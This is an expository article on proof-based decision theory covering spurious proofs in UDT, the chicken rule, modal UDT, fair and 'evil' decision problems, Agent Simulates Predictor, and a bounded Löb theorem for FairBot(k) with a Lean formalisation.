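The argument that shows two FairBots cooperate also shows that the agent here chooses the smaller payoff. It works only if PA can prove the order in which the agent checks payoffs. Otherwise, step 3 could fail, because the agent might find the proof of 10 first.

A badly designed proof search can cause the same failure. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that receives a proof from another program, checks that it is valid, and takes the action it shows to be best. The other program searches for a proof of X, "taking the 5 gives 5, and doing anything else gives at most 5". If X is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent takes the 5, and X is true. X is therefore provable by Löb's theorem, so the agent receives a valid proof and takes the smaller payoff.

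Slepnev warns that this could happen without malicious intent. Suppose the world performs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. An ordinary proof that 10 is the better choice has to include the steps of that calculation, but the spurious proof can leave them out. A search that favours short proofs might then find the spurious one first.

To recognise spurious implications, a reader of Slepnev's 2011 post suggested rejecting "if P, then Q" when the shortest way to prove it is to refute P or prove Q outright. Another participant replied that changing the formal system can make some proofs longer than others, so the test would depend on details irrelevant to the decision. A different suggestion was to imagine a small chance that the agent acts at random, so that no action is impossible. But in Newcomb's problem the predictor's copy of the agent would have to make the same random choice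 as the agent, which is unrealistic for separate players in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Playing chicken and searching from the top

Nesov's solution, used as the first step of Slepnev's 2011 agent, is that if PA proves the agent won't take some action, the agent takes it. This is known as "playing chicken with the universe". The rule never makes the agent act, because PA would then have proved a falsehood. Since PA can't prove that the agent avoids any action, spurious implications can't be derived from such a proof.

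Modal UDT achieves much the same thing through the order of its search. Suppose PA proves that the agent doesn't take action i. PA then also proves that action i implies the best outcome on the list, so the search stops in its first round, at action i or an earlier action. It can't stop at action i, because the agent would then take an action that PA has proved it doesn't take. So it stops at an earlier action that provably implies the best outcome, and the agent gets that outcome because PA is sound.

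So either the agent gets the best outcome on the list, or PA doesn't rule out any of its actions and none of the implications the agent finds is spurious in this sense. The first case allows harmless spurious implications. Suppose the list for Newcomb's problem contained only 1,000,000 and 1,000, with one-boxing tried first. The agent would one-box at every world, so PA would prove that it one-boxes. PA would then also prove that two-boxing implies 1,000,000, but the search would already have stopped at one-boxing.

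The table compares three agents in the 5-and-10 problem: Benson-Tilsen's agent, which checks for a payoff of 0 before 10; the same agent with the chicken rule added; and modal UDT, which considers payoffs of 10, 5 and 0 in that order. Both the chicken rule and modal UDT consider taking the 5 before taking the 10.

| Agent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks 0 before 10 | Takes 5 | Takes 5 | Takes 5 | Takes 5 |
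| Same agent with the chicken rule | Takes 5 | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | Takes 10 |
| Modal UDT | Takes 5 | Takes 10 | Takes 10 | Takes 10 |

The first agent doesn't take the 10 at any world, so nothing refutes the spurious claim that taking it would give 0. The other two take it at world 1 because they didn't take it at world 0. From then on, PA can't prove that claim.

Benson-Tilsen proves that agents of the first kind, which search through the payoffs for each action in a known order, are guaranteed the best result only if the search for every action starts with the highest payoff. Otherwise, a world could attach a huge payoff to an action that the agent has provably rejected. If the 10 in the example became 1,000,000, the first agent would still take the 5. When there is no highest possible payoff, the search can start with an imaginary payoff larger than any number, which has the same effect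 as the chicken rule.

Benson-Tilsen later extended the argument to a wider class of agents. These agents get answers about the payoffs from an oracle, and they must reach a decision whatever the answers are, as long as the answers are consistent. If such an agent does best in every world that simply assigns a payoff to each action, it must play chicken with each action in turn and then take the one with the highest provable payoff.

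Even so, Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep the rule. The rule is harder to adapt to agents that use probabilities. Such an agent evaluates an action by assuming that it will take that action, but this calculation is undefined if the action has probability zero. The obvious counterpart of playing chicken is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal amount.

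### Does a provable implication describe what would happen?

Any method of choosing needs some account of what would happen if the agent acted differently. This is puzzling for a deterministic program because it has only one possible output, and any other choice would contradict the laws of arithmetic. Proof-based UDT replaces "what would happen if I took action i?" with "which outcome does action i provably imply?"

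One advantage of this approach is that nobody has to tell the agent where its copies are. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein contrast it with drawing a diagram that links each algorithm to everything that depends on it. To draw the diagram, someone would have to recognise the agent's algorithm even if it were written in another programming language or deliberately obscured. A proof of "if the agent cooperates, it gets 2" already accounts for any copies that affect the result.

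Benson-Tilsen mentions a simpler alternative for worlds where the outcome depends only on the action taken. The agent could look for proofs about what *any* program would get by taking a given action, which would give the right payoffs without spurious proofs about the agent's own choice. But the aim was to understand agents that can reason about the consequences of their own algorithm's output, including by recognising copies of themselves.

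Soares and Fallenstein doubt that provable implication is the right account of what would happen if a program acted differently. They consider a world that pays 3, 2 and 1 for the actions High, Med and Low, and a program that always outputs Low. If we use proof-based UDT to find the best action for this program, and it checks Med before High, it recommends Med. This is because PA proves that the program doesn't output Med, and therefore that outputting Med implies a payoff of 3. The problem doesn't arise when UDT evaluates its own choice, since its search makes such proofs impossible or harmless. But the right account should also work for other programs.

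One might reply that a program that always outputs Low has no real choice. Soares and Fallenstein ask how complex a procedure must be to count as an agent, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is one. Soares's *A different angle on UDT* considers a "global" version of UDT that calculates the best strategy for any agent in any world. This version needs an answer to these questions, but an agent that only evaluates itself can avoid them.

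They also object that a provable implication may not exist. PA may be too weak to prove what an action leads to, especially if other agents in the world are searching for proofs about what UDT will do. The proof-using predictor in Newcomb's problem is a simple example of such an agent. In a world with chance events, an action may not imply any particular outcome, so the agent would need to compare expected payoffs instead.

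Soares and Fallenstein also describe Slepnev's game, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each receives their own number if the two add up to 10 or less, and otherwise both get nothing. The human knows that the agent is good at prediction and so writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1. This is the best reply to 9, so the agent hasn't made a mistake about the consequences of its options. But the human chose 9 only because the agent would respond with 1, and Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power leaves the agent worse off.

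To partly repair the High, Med and Low example, Fallenstein proposed that action i leads to outcome j only if PA proves that taking i implies j *and* doesn't prove that the agent avoids i. For the program that always outputs Low, this definition gives no answer about High or Med, which is better than giving a wrong answer.

However, Fallenstein found a case where the repaired definition gives a wrong answer for modal UDT itself. The agent has two actions, and there are three possible outcomes. Action 2 always gives the middle outcome. Action 1 gives the worst outcome if PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1, and the best outcome otherwise. If PA is sound, an agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, because PA can't have proved that it wouldn't take action 1. The table shows what modal UDT does.

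| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves that the agent avoids action 1 | T | F | F | F |
| **Action** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Outcome** | Worst | Middle | Middle | Middle |

Modal UDT takes action 1 only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent and so proves everything, including that the agent avoids action 1. The outcome there is the worst, so PA proves that action 1 implies the worst outcome, and the agent chooses action 2. The implication passes Fallenstein's test because PA does not prove that the agent avoids action 1.

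Playing chicken ensures that the agent takes every action at some world, but the actions it rejects occur only at worlds where some theory in the tower above PA is inconsistent. In Newcomb's problem, the agent two-boxes only at world 1, where PA+1 is inconsistent. This is harmless, because two-boxing pays 1,000 there just as it would in reality. In Fallenstein's example, the world's response depends on what PA can prove, so the inconsistency changes the outcome. An agent that takes action 1 without searching for proofs gets the best outcome, while modal UDT gets only the middle one.

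## Can one decision theory do best on every fair problem?

Any decision theory will lose on a problem rigged against it. For example, a predictor might pay 1,000,000 to everyone except agents that use modal UDT, but that would not make modal UDT a bad way to reason. Defenders of causal decision theory have made a similar complaint about Newcomb's problem since the 1970s, arguing that it punishes people for being rational. To compare decision theories, we need a way to tell fair problems from unfair ones.

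*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which introduces a close relative of UDT, calls a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard, because the predictor responds only to the agent's action. It would be unfair if the predictor scanned the agent's brain and withheld the money from anyone who followed causal decision theory. According to the paper, no theory can win everywhere, but one might match or beat every rival on fair problems, if someone can make fairness precise. Fallenstein had already defined fairness precisely for modal decision problems in November 2014, and used the definition to prove two theorems that at first seem to contradict each other.

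### Fairness as a formula

A modal decision problem P is a list of formulas, one for each outcome, with variables for the agent's actions. Let a and b stand for the actions of two agents. The formula a ↔ b means that they take the same action, and P(a) ↔ P(b) means that they get the same outcome. Fallenstein calls P *provably extensional* if

> GL ⊢ (a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

In a fair problem, two agents that take the same action provably get the same outcome, however they reached their decisions. The problem amounts to a list that assigns one outcome to each action, although the outcomes may be hard to work out.

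Newcomb's problem is provably extensional if the predictor runs the agent. The formulas for its four outcomes are then ⊥, a₁, a₂ and ⊥. No variable is inside a box, so the condition follows from propositional logic alone. The same is true of any problem whose formulas have no variables inside boxes.

The condition fails if the predictor fills the closed box only when PA proves that the agent one-boxes. An agent that always one-boxes then gets 1,000,000. An agent that one-boxes exactly when PA is consistent also one-boxes, but it gets 0 because PA can't prove that it does.

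A problem can also be fair without being provably fair. In Fallenstein's example with three outcomes, action 1 is bad only if PA proves that the agent avoids it. So if PA is sound, every agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. But PA can't prove that it is sound, so it can't prove that the problem gives all these agents the same outcome.

### The evil problem

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, posted by the LessWrong user drnickbone in May 2012, describes a problem that looks fair but defeats timeless decision theory (TDT). TDT is an earlier theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky that, like UDT, treats a choice as the output of an algorithm that may run in several places. The predictor simulates a TDT agent facing this problem and puts 1,000,000 in the closed box if the simulated agent one-boxes. The other box holds 1,000 as usual.

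A TDT agent reasons that it will make the same choice as the simulation, so it one-boxes and gets 1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the closed box is full because the simulated agent one-boxed, so it takes both boxes and gets 1,001,000. The TDT agent gets less than every other agent, even though the payoff depends only on which boxes an agent takes.

Fallenstein turned this into a theorem about every modal decision theory T, provided that there are at least two actions and two outcomes. The "evil" problem for T gives the second-best outcome to any agent that does what T would do in this very problem, and the best outcome to any agent that does something else. The description is circular, but the fixed point theorem makes sense of it:

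1. Let F(a, b) be a problem that gives the best outcome if the actions a and b differ and the second-best if they are the same.
2. The fixed point theorem gives a list B of closed formulas that describe what T does when this problem compares T with itself. GL proves Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F(B, B)) for every action i.
3. Let the evil problem be P(a) = F(a, B). The formulas in B have no variables, so every variable in P is outside the boxes. P is therefore provably extensional.
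4. By step 2, T's action on P is B. The two actions that P compares are the same, so T gets the second-best outcome.
5. Exactly one action is the one that T really takes. A theory that always takes some other action, without any reasoning, gets the best outcome.

The table shows modal UDT's search, with action 1 tried first, on a problem with two actions and two outcomes. The best outcome is impossible, so its formula is ⊥, and the second-best is certain.

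| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □(A₁ → ⊥): action 1 implies the best outcome | T | F | F | F |
| □(A₂ → ⊥): action 2 implies the best outcome | T | T | F | F |
| **Action** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Modal UDT takes action 1, and an agent that always takes action 2 beats it.

### Is it a fair test?

Some readers of drnickbone's post thought that the problem covertly discriminated against TDT. One suggested that a TDT agent with an irrelevant comment added to its source code could see that it was not the agent in the simulation, and could then safely take both boxes. drnickbone replied that if such trivial differences let TDT agents treat their choices as unconnected, they might stop cooperating with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma and end up like CliqueBots. Each modified version would also have an evil problem of its own. Comments make no difference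 in Fallenstein's version, because it compares the agents' actions rather than their source code.

Another reader proposed a version that treats two theories symmetrically. The predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a follower of causal decision theory, and fills the closed box if the simulated agent one-boxes. The TDT agent one-boxes and averages 500,000, while the causal decision theorist two-boxes and averages 501,000. One-boxing is still the TDT agent's best choice, because if it also two-boxed, both agents would get only 1,000.

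Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2014 paper on modal agents, objected that a rival can win on an evil problem only by computing for longer than UDT. The rival has to work out what UDT will do and then do something else, and UDT cannot compute for longer than itself. (A rival that always takes the better action without computing anything is right only by luck.) Christiano suggested the weaker standard that UDT should do at least as well as any rival once UDT learns what the rival does.

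Christiano then found a counterexample to this standard too. In it, the predictor fills the closed box if a UDT agent would one-box *after learning that a causal decision theorist two-boxes*. The UDT agent learns this and one-boxes, because otherwise the box would be empty. It gets 1,000,000, and the causal decision theorist gets 1,001,000.

Choosing at random doesn't help much either. Christiano noted that an agent could escape Fallenstein's problem if the world couldn't observe its random numbers, but drnickbone's original post included a problem for such agents. A predictor calculates how likely a TDT agent is to choose each of ten boxes and puts 1,000,000 in the least likely one, or the lowest-numbered of these if there is a tie. A TDT agent therefore has at most a 10% chance of winning, which it achieves by choosing each box with equal probability. The money is then in box 1, where any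 other agent can find it. With N boxes, the TDT agent's chance is at most 1/N.

How much these problems count against a theory depends on what the agent is compared with. Fallenstein distinguishes whether a *different agent* would have done better from whether *this agent* would have done better by acting differently. On an evil problem, a different agent would have done better, but T could not have, since the problem would have penalised whichever action it took. *Functional Decision Theory* reports an unsuccessful search for an intuitively fair problem on which its theory loses to a rival. That result is hard to accept unless intuition rules out evil problems, because they satisfy the paper's own informal definition of fairness.

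### A theorem in the other direction

Fallenstein's second result is that modal UDT can do as well as any agent on a provably extensional problem, as long as it reasons from the right axioms.

**Optimality theorem.** For every provably extensional problem P, there is a true closed formula φ such that modal UDT, when it searches for proofs in PA+φ (PA with φ added as an axiom), gets the best outcome any agent can get on P.

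The proof adapts a result that Fallenstein had worked out with Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran about agents with limited proof length. P assigns one outcome to each action. Let φ be the statement that gives the outcome of every action. Let j be the best of these outcomes, and let i be an action that leads to it.

1. P is provably extensional, so PA proves that if modal UDT takes action i, it gets the same outcome as any other agent that takes action i.
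2. By φ, that outcome is j. So PA+φ proves that taking action i implies outcome j.
3. Modal UDT searches from the best outcome to the worst, so it stops when it reaches this implication, if it has not stopped already.
4. Wherever it stops, it has found a proof that some action implies some outcome, and it takes that action. PA+φ is sound because PA is sound and φ is true. The implication is therefore true, and the agent gets that outcome.
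5. The outcome is at least as good as j, because the search had not gone past j. No agent can do better than j, so the outcome is j.

Spurious proofs do no harm here. If the search stopped at a spurious proof, the agent would take the action the proof is about, and a sound theory can't prove a false implication about an action the agent takes.

One could object that the axiom φ gives the agent the answers. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version of the result, suggested by Christiano. Modal UDT does at least as well as a rival on a provably extensional problem if its axioms are true and prove which action the rival takes and what outcome the rival gets. By extensionality, modal UDT would get the same outcome from the same action, so its search ends at that action or at one with an outcome at least as good. In Christiano's variant of Newcomb's problem, the UDT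 agent learned only the rival's action and did not know the rival's outcome, which depended on its own choice.

Fallenstein and Herreshoff then found that a strong enough statement of consistency can replace the specially chosen axiom. The truth value of a closed formula stops changing after finitely many worlds, so if φ is true, some theory PA+n proves it. Modal UDT therefore does best on P if it searches in PA+n for a large enough n. The fact about closed formulas was already in the work of the logician George Boolos. Fallenstein checked that the theorem also holds for a version of modal UDT that plays chicken explicitly.

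### How both theorems can be true

The optimality theorem guarantees a large enough n for each provably extensional problem. No single n is large enough for all of them, because each version of modal UDT has its own evil problem.

The table shows what happens when modal UDT searches for proofs in PA+2 but faces the evil problem for the PA version. The first row gives the action that the PA version takes, which is the one the problem penalises.

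| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised action | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Action of modal UDT in PA+2** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Outcome** | Second-best | Best | Second-best | Best | Best |

Worlds 0 and 1 don't affect what PA+2 can prove, and from world 2 onwards the problem always penalises action 1. PA+2 can therefore prove that action 2 is better, and the agent takes it. But the PA+2 version gets only the second-best outcome on its own evil problem, where the PA+4 version would get the best.

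How large n must be depends on how deeply the problem nests its boxes. A closed formula with boxes nested d deep keeps the same truth value from world d onward, so PA+d proves it if it is true. Modal UDT in PA+n therefore does best on every provably extensional problem with boxes nested at most n deep, so its own evil problem must nest them more deeply.

An agent that searched for proofs in a single theory combining all the theories PA+n would do best on every provably extensional problem that modal formulas can express. However, no modal formula of the kind used here could describe the agent itself, and someone could still write an evil problem for it directly in arithmetic.

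### When the world predicts by proof

In a provably extensional problem, the agent can only prove things about the world, while the world responds to what the agent actually does. LaVictoire, working with Herreshoff, showed that optimality fails if the world also relies on proofs.

In each of two problems, an agent goes left or right. The first pays a prize if PA proves that the agent goes left, and the second pays a prize if PA proves that it goes right. Either prize can be won by an agent that always goes in the required direction. No modal decision theory wins both, for the same reason that no modal agent can get both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. Any such theory makes the same move at world 0 in both problems, so in one of them PA cannot prove that the agent makes the winning move.

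This pair of problems also shows that two decision theories can't always be combined into one that does well wherever either of them does. Online discussions of decision theory have proposed such a combined theory, which would work out which kind of problem it faces and then follow the theory that does well on that kind. On this pair, it would have to make different moves at world 0, before it has any way to tell the problems apart.

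A modal agent still cannot win both prizes if the predictors use PA+100 instead of PA. A comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* suggests that it could, by making one move if a proof search succeeds and the other if it fails. But a predictor that uses PA+100 ignores the agent's moves at worlds 0 to 99, so at every world up to 100 it awards the prize whatever the agent does. The two problems are therefore the same up to that point, and the agent makes the same move in both at world 100. This is the first move that the predictors take into account, so one of them again has no proof.

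Modal UDT fails less badly on Fallenstein's example with three outcomes. In PA it gets only the middle outcome, but in PA+1 it gets the best. At world 1 the PA+1 version still takes action 1, because its search ignores world 0. PA no longer "proves" there that the agent avoids action 1, so the agent gets the best outcome and keeps taking action 1. If the problem refers to proofs in PA+1 instead, the PA+1 version also gets the middle outcome.

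### A predictor that is never strong enough

Strengthening the predictor from PA to PA+100 lets it prove much more, but it can still fail to predict an agent that uses only the first few theories in the tower. LaVictoire had conjectured that PA+100 would succeed on simple problems with an agent called *escalating modal UDT*, which runs its first search in PA, the second in PA+1, the third in PA+2, and so on. Each search can then take into account that the earlier ones failed, which ordinary modal UDT can't prove. LaVictoire also conjectured that the agent would choose the best action among those that the predictor predicts correctly. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* gives a counterexample to each conjecture.

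In the counterexample to the first, the agent chooses between two actions, called Risky and Safe here. Safe pays 5. Risky pays 10 if PA+100 proves that the agent plays Safe, and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for proofs in this order:

1. PA proves that Risky implies 10.
2. PA+1 proves that Safe implies 10.
3. PA+2 proves that Risky implies 5.
4. PA+3 proves that Safe implies 5.

The fourth search is bound to succeed, so the agent never gets further than that. The table shows what it does.

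| | Worlds 0 to 100 | World 101 | World 102 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA+100 proves that the agent plays Safe | T | F | F | F |
| Payoff for Risky | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Search 1 succeeds | T | T | F | F |
| Search 2 succeeds | T | T | T | F |
| **Action** | Risky | Risky | Safe | Safe |
| **Payoff** | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Provability in PA+100 does not depend on worlds 0 to 99, so the first row is true up to world 100 whatever the agent does. Risky therefore pays 10 at all these worlds, the agent's first search succeeds, and it plays Risky. At world 101, the predictor's search depends on world 100, where the agent plays Risky, so the predictor finds no proof of Safe and Risky pays 0. The agent still plays Risky because its first search depends only on worlds 0 to 100.

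At world 102 the first search fails. The second succeeds because the agent has not played Safe at any lower world, so nothing refutes the claim that Safe implies 10. The agent plays Safe and gets 5, which refutes the claim. From world 103 onwards the first three searches fail and the fourth succeeds, so the agent keeps playing Safe.

The agent therefore actually plays Safe. PA+102 can prove this, but PA+100 can't, because the agent plays Risky at worlds 100 and 101. But using a stronger predictor changes the problem, and so changes the agent's behaviour. With PA+102 as the predictor, the agent would play Risky until world 103, and the prediction would fail again.

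The other counterexample swaps the payoffs for Risky, which now gives 0 if PA+100 proves that the agent plays Safe, and 10 otherwise. This time the agent settles on Safe from world 3 onwards, and PA+100 predicts this correctly. The agent gets 5, while an agent that always plays Risky gets 10, also with a correct prediction. Escalating modal UDT fails to get 10 because PA can't prove that PA+100 doesn't prove that the agent plays Safe.

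The post suggests a predictor that uses PA+Π₁, which adds to PA every true statement of the form "every number has property P", where a computer can check whether any given number has P. "No number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA" is one such statement, and so is the consistency of each PA+n. No computer program could list all these axioms, so the predictor would need an oracle.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

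In a problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent loses because it has *more* computing power than its predictor. Slepnev published the problem in 2011, drawing on an observation by Gary Drescher. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has limited computing power but can still reason about the agent in general terms. The agent can simulate the predictor step by step and find out what it did. The agent therefore treats the contents of the closed box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets 1,000.

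LaVictoire's *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) gives a formal model that separates two kinds of strength, having stronger axioms and being able to search more proofs. One party searches all proofs in PA. The other searches only proofs up to some large length N, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which prove that PA is sound.

| Agent searches | Predictor searches | Agent's choice | Agent's payoff |
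|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to length N | All PA proofs | One-boxes | 1,000,000 |
| All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length N | Two-boxes | 1,000 |

Both results depend on a lemma about programs that provably halt within a fixed time. ZFC can show in a short proof that such a program gives a certain output if and only if PA proves that it does. If PA proves it, ZFC can conclude that it is true, because ZFC proves that PA is sound. Conversely, if the program gives that output, PA can prove this by writing out the whole computation.

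When the agent has the stronger axioms, its search has a length limit, so the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes exactly when PA proves that it does, which is when the predictor fills the box. The agent therefore finds a proof that one-boxing implies a payoff of 1,000,000 and no proof of anything better, so it one-boxes. PA can verify this by following the agent's search to its end, so the predictor fills the box.

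When the predictor has the stronger axioms, its search is the one with a length limit, and PA can prove how that search ends. PA then proves that two-boxing implies a payoff of 1,001,000 if the box is full, or 1,000 if it is empty, and the agent two-boxes in either case. All this has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor proves that the agent two-boxes, and the predictor leaves the box empty.

One could defend the agent's choice on the grounds that PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no guarantee that the predictor is reliable. A commenter on the post grants this but still worries that PA proves "one-boxing implies 0" and not "one-boxing implies 1,000,000". If an agent that acts on provable implications can calculate the prediction, it treats the prediction as fixed, even though the prediction depends on how the agent reasons.

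The problem persists without the length limits. *Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, removes the limits by giving one party an oracle for ZFC and the other a more powerful oracle for PA+Π₁. The agent again one-boxes when it has the stronger axioms and two-boxes when it has the more powerful oracle.

Readers of Slepnev's post had wondered whether the agent could avoid a payoff of 1,000 by proving that relying on very long proofs leads to it, and then using only short ones. Slepnev wanted a decision theory that would do this automatically, but the one in the formal model does not. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists later posts about the problem, one of which is about whether the problem is fair. The problem is not extensional, because an agent that one-boxes after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow gets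 0, while an agent that simply one-boxes gets 1,000,000. The optimality theorem therefore doesn't apply to it.

### Problems with several reasoning agents

An opponent that reasons about the agent is a predictor that relies on proofs. FairBot, for instance, acts like the predictor that fills the closed box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes, and modal UDT does no better against FairBot than against that predictor. The table shows modal UDT's match against FairBot when modal UDT considers cooperation before defection.

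| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C | C | D | D | D |
| **Modal UDT** | C | D | D | C | Default |
| **Modal UDT's payoff** | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 or −1 |

Modal UDT's defection at world 1 alone makes FairBot defect from world 2 onwards. Modal UDT ends up taking its default action, and gets 0 if the default is to defect and −1 if it is to cooperate. CooperateBot, which does no reasoning, gets 2 against FairBot.

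Stronger axioms don't help modal UDT. If it searches for proofs in PA+n, it cooperates for n more worlds and then makes the same sequence of moves. It does cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but that problem is extensional, because the copy's move is the agent's move.

PrudentBot gets a payoff of 2 against FairBot by following a rule that Barasz and colleagues designed for the Prisoner's Dilemma, not by searching for the action with the best provable consequences. The optimality theorem gives no way to derive such a rule from a game's payoffs, because it covers only problems in which nobody else is reasoning about the agent.

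## Does the cooperation survive a limit on proof length?

The original FairBot needs an oracle because its search may never end. FairBot(k), a version that a computer could run, checks every string of at most k characters, cooperates if one of them is a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Several papers call it DUPOC or DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The limit is on characters rather than lines because a three-line proof could have a line too long for any computer to store.

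FairBot(k) always halts, but it can take a very long time. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell write the search in Python, over strings made from the 100 printable characters. There are 10²⁰ strings of exactly ten characters, and all are too short to prove even that DefectBot defects. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be plenty for that proof.

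The order of the search affects the running time but not the outcome. If both programs happened to try the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjecture that two copies with a modern theorem prover, which searches more efficiently, could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but they leave this as an open problem.

Some earlier results carry over easily. If the formal system proves only truths, FairBot(k) never cooperates with a defector, whatever k is, so it always defects against DefectBot. It cooperates with CooperateBot once k is large enough for the short proof that CooperateBot cooperates.

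Two copies of FairBot(k) are harder to analyse. Löb's theorem shows that a proof of cooperation exists but doesn't limit its length, so the proof might be longer than k characters. Raising k doesn't obviously help, because it changes the programs and therefore the sentence they need to prove.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch solved this problem in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) and published the final version in 2019. Let S be a formal system such as PA, and let □ₖφ mean that φ has a proof in S of at most k characters. FairBot(k) needs the following case of the theorem.

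**Bounded Löb's theorem.** Let p(k) be a formula about a number k. If S proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then there is a threshold such that S proves p(k) for every k above it.

The theorem covers all values of k at once, which keeps the proofs short. A single proof that covers every k has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only the characters needed to write k, about the logarithm of k. For large k, the result therefore fits easily within k characters.

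The proof follows the usual proof of Löb's theorem while keeping track of lengths. Let E(n) be the number of characters that S needs to verify a proof of n characters. Let m be a smaller limit that depends on k, such as the square of log k. It has to grow faster than log k but slowly enough that E(m) stays well below k. A version of the diagonal lemma gives a formula ψ(k) for which S proves, for every k,

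> ψ(k) ↔ (□ₘψ(k) → p(k)).

The argument then runs as follows, where "about log k" allows for constant factors.

1. Suppose that ψ(k) has a proof of at most m characters.
2. The equivalence has a proof of fixed length that covers every k, and applying it to one k takes about log k characters. So □ₘψ(k) → p(k) has a proof of about m + log k characters.
3. S can verify the proof from step 1, which gives a proof of □ₘψ(k) with at most E(m) characters.
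4. Joining these two proofs gives a proof of p(k) with about m + E(m) + log k characters. For large k this is less than k, so □ₖp(k) holds.
5. The premise of the theorem then gives p(k).
6. S can carry out steps 1 to 5 for every large k. It therefore proves □ₘψ(k) → p(k), which is equivalent to ψ(k).
7. The proof in step 6 also has a fixed length, so for a particular k it takes about log k characters, which is less than m. So □ₘψ(k) holds.
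8. Steps 6 and 7 give p(k).

Let p(k) be the sentence "FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy". If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, FairBot(k) finds it and cooperates. S can prove this from the program's definition for every k, so the premise holds. Two copies of FairBot(k) therefore cooperate for every k above some threshold.

Critch also proves a result for programs with different code and different limits. FairBot(m) can't prove "FairBot(n) cooperates with FairBot(m)" if n is written out in full and has more than m digits. Critch therefore gives each program an extra allowance of proof length that grows with the length of its opponent's code. A program with limit k is *G-fair* if S proves that it cooperates whenever a proof of its opponent's cooperation has at most k + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code. If G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate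 when both their limits are above some threshold. When the work of verifying a proof is proportional to the proof's length, G(ℓ) = 7ℓ² is enough.

### What the formal system has to be able to do

Critch, Dennis and Russell make four assumptions about S:

- S can express every computable function.
- S can write the number k in about log k characters.
- S allows abbreviations inside proofs.
- S can verify a proof of n characters in at most e × n characters, where e is a constant.

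The second assumption rules out PA's usual notation, which writes 5 as SSSSS0. In that notation, the sentence "FairBot(k) cooperates with its copy" would already have more than k characters. Binary notation avoids the problem.

The last assumption is the hardest to justify. In 2016 Critch thought it reasonable to expect that the work of verifying a proof in practical systems would be proportional to the proof's length, because checking a step mostly means comparing strings. The theorem requires much less, only that E applied to any multiple of log k stays well below k. Any polynomial E satisfies this condition, because a power of log k is far smaller than k once k is large enough, but an exponential E doesn't, because the exponential of a multiple of log k is a power of k.

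Duclaux and colleagues removed the need for these assumptions in November 2026 by working in one specific system. The system is PA plus two constants, which stand for cooperation and defection, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1. They measure proof length by counting symbols.

| Assumption | In the system of Duclaux and colleagues |
|---|---|
| S expresses every computable function | True, because S contains PA |
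| S writes k in about log k characters | True, because S uses binary numerals |
| S allows abbreviations | Not needed |
| S verifies proofs at a cost proportional to their length | Replaced by a proved bound, a polynomial of degree 16 |

A polynomial of degree 16 is enough because the argument only verifies proofs whose length is a power of log k. But this bound is of little use for practical values of k. Even without constant factors, the sixteenth power of log₂ k stays above k until k reaches about 3 × 10³². Verification may require far less than this bound allows, so cooperation could begin at a much smaller k.

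### The proofs in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues checked the whole theory in Lean. Their code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and 96,000 of those lines prove the polynomial bound. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The project took about two months.

Lean's kernel checks every theorem, so the reliability of a proof doesn't depend on who or what wrote it, but the kernel can't check whether the definitions capture what people mean by "proof length" or "the move a program makes". Duclaux and colleagues therefore list the ten definitions that all the results depend on, so that a reader can inspect them without reading the rest of the code. They add no axioms to Lean's three standard ones.

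The code proves what the outcome of FairBot(k)'s search would be instead of running it, since the search would take far too long. An earlier Lean project, *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, covered nine programs with handwritten outcome proofs. An AI system then proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again without help.

### The cost of proving that a search fails

The FairBot result depends on a search that succeeds, but other matches depend on one program proving that another program's search fails. PA can never prove this when the search is unbounded, which is why PrudentBot uses PA+1. When the search is limited to proofs of at most k symbols, the failure can be proved in S by checking that none of the finitely many strings of that length is the proof in question. Written out, however, this check is exponentially longer than k.

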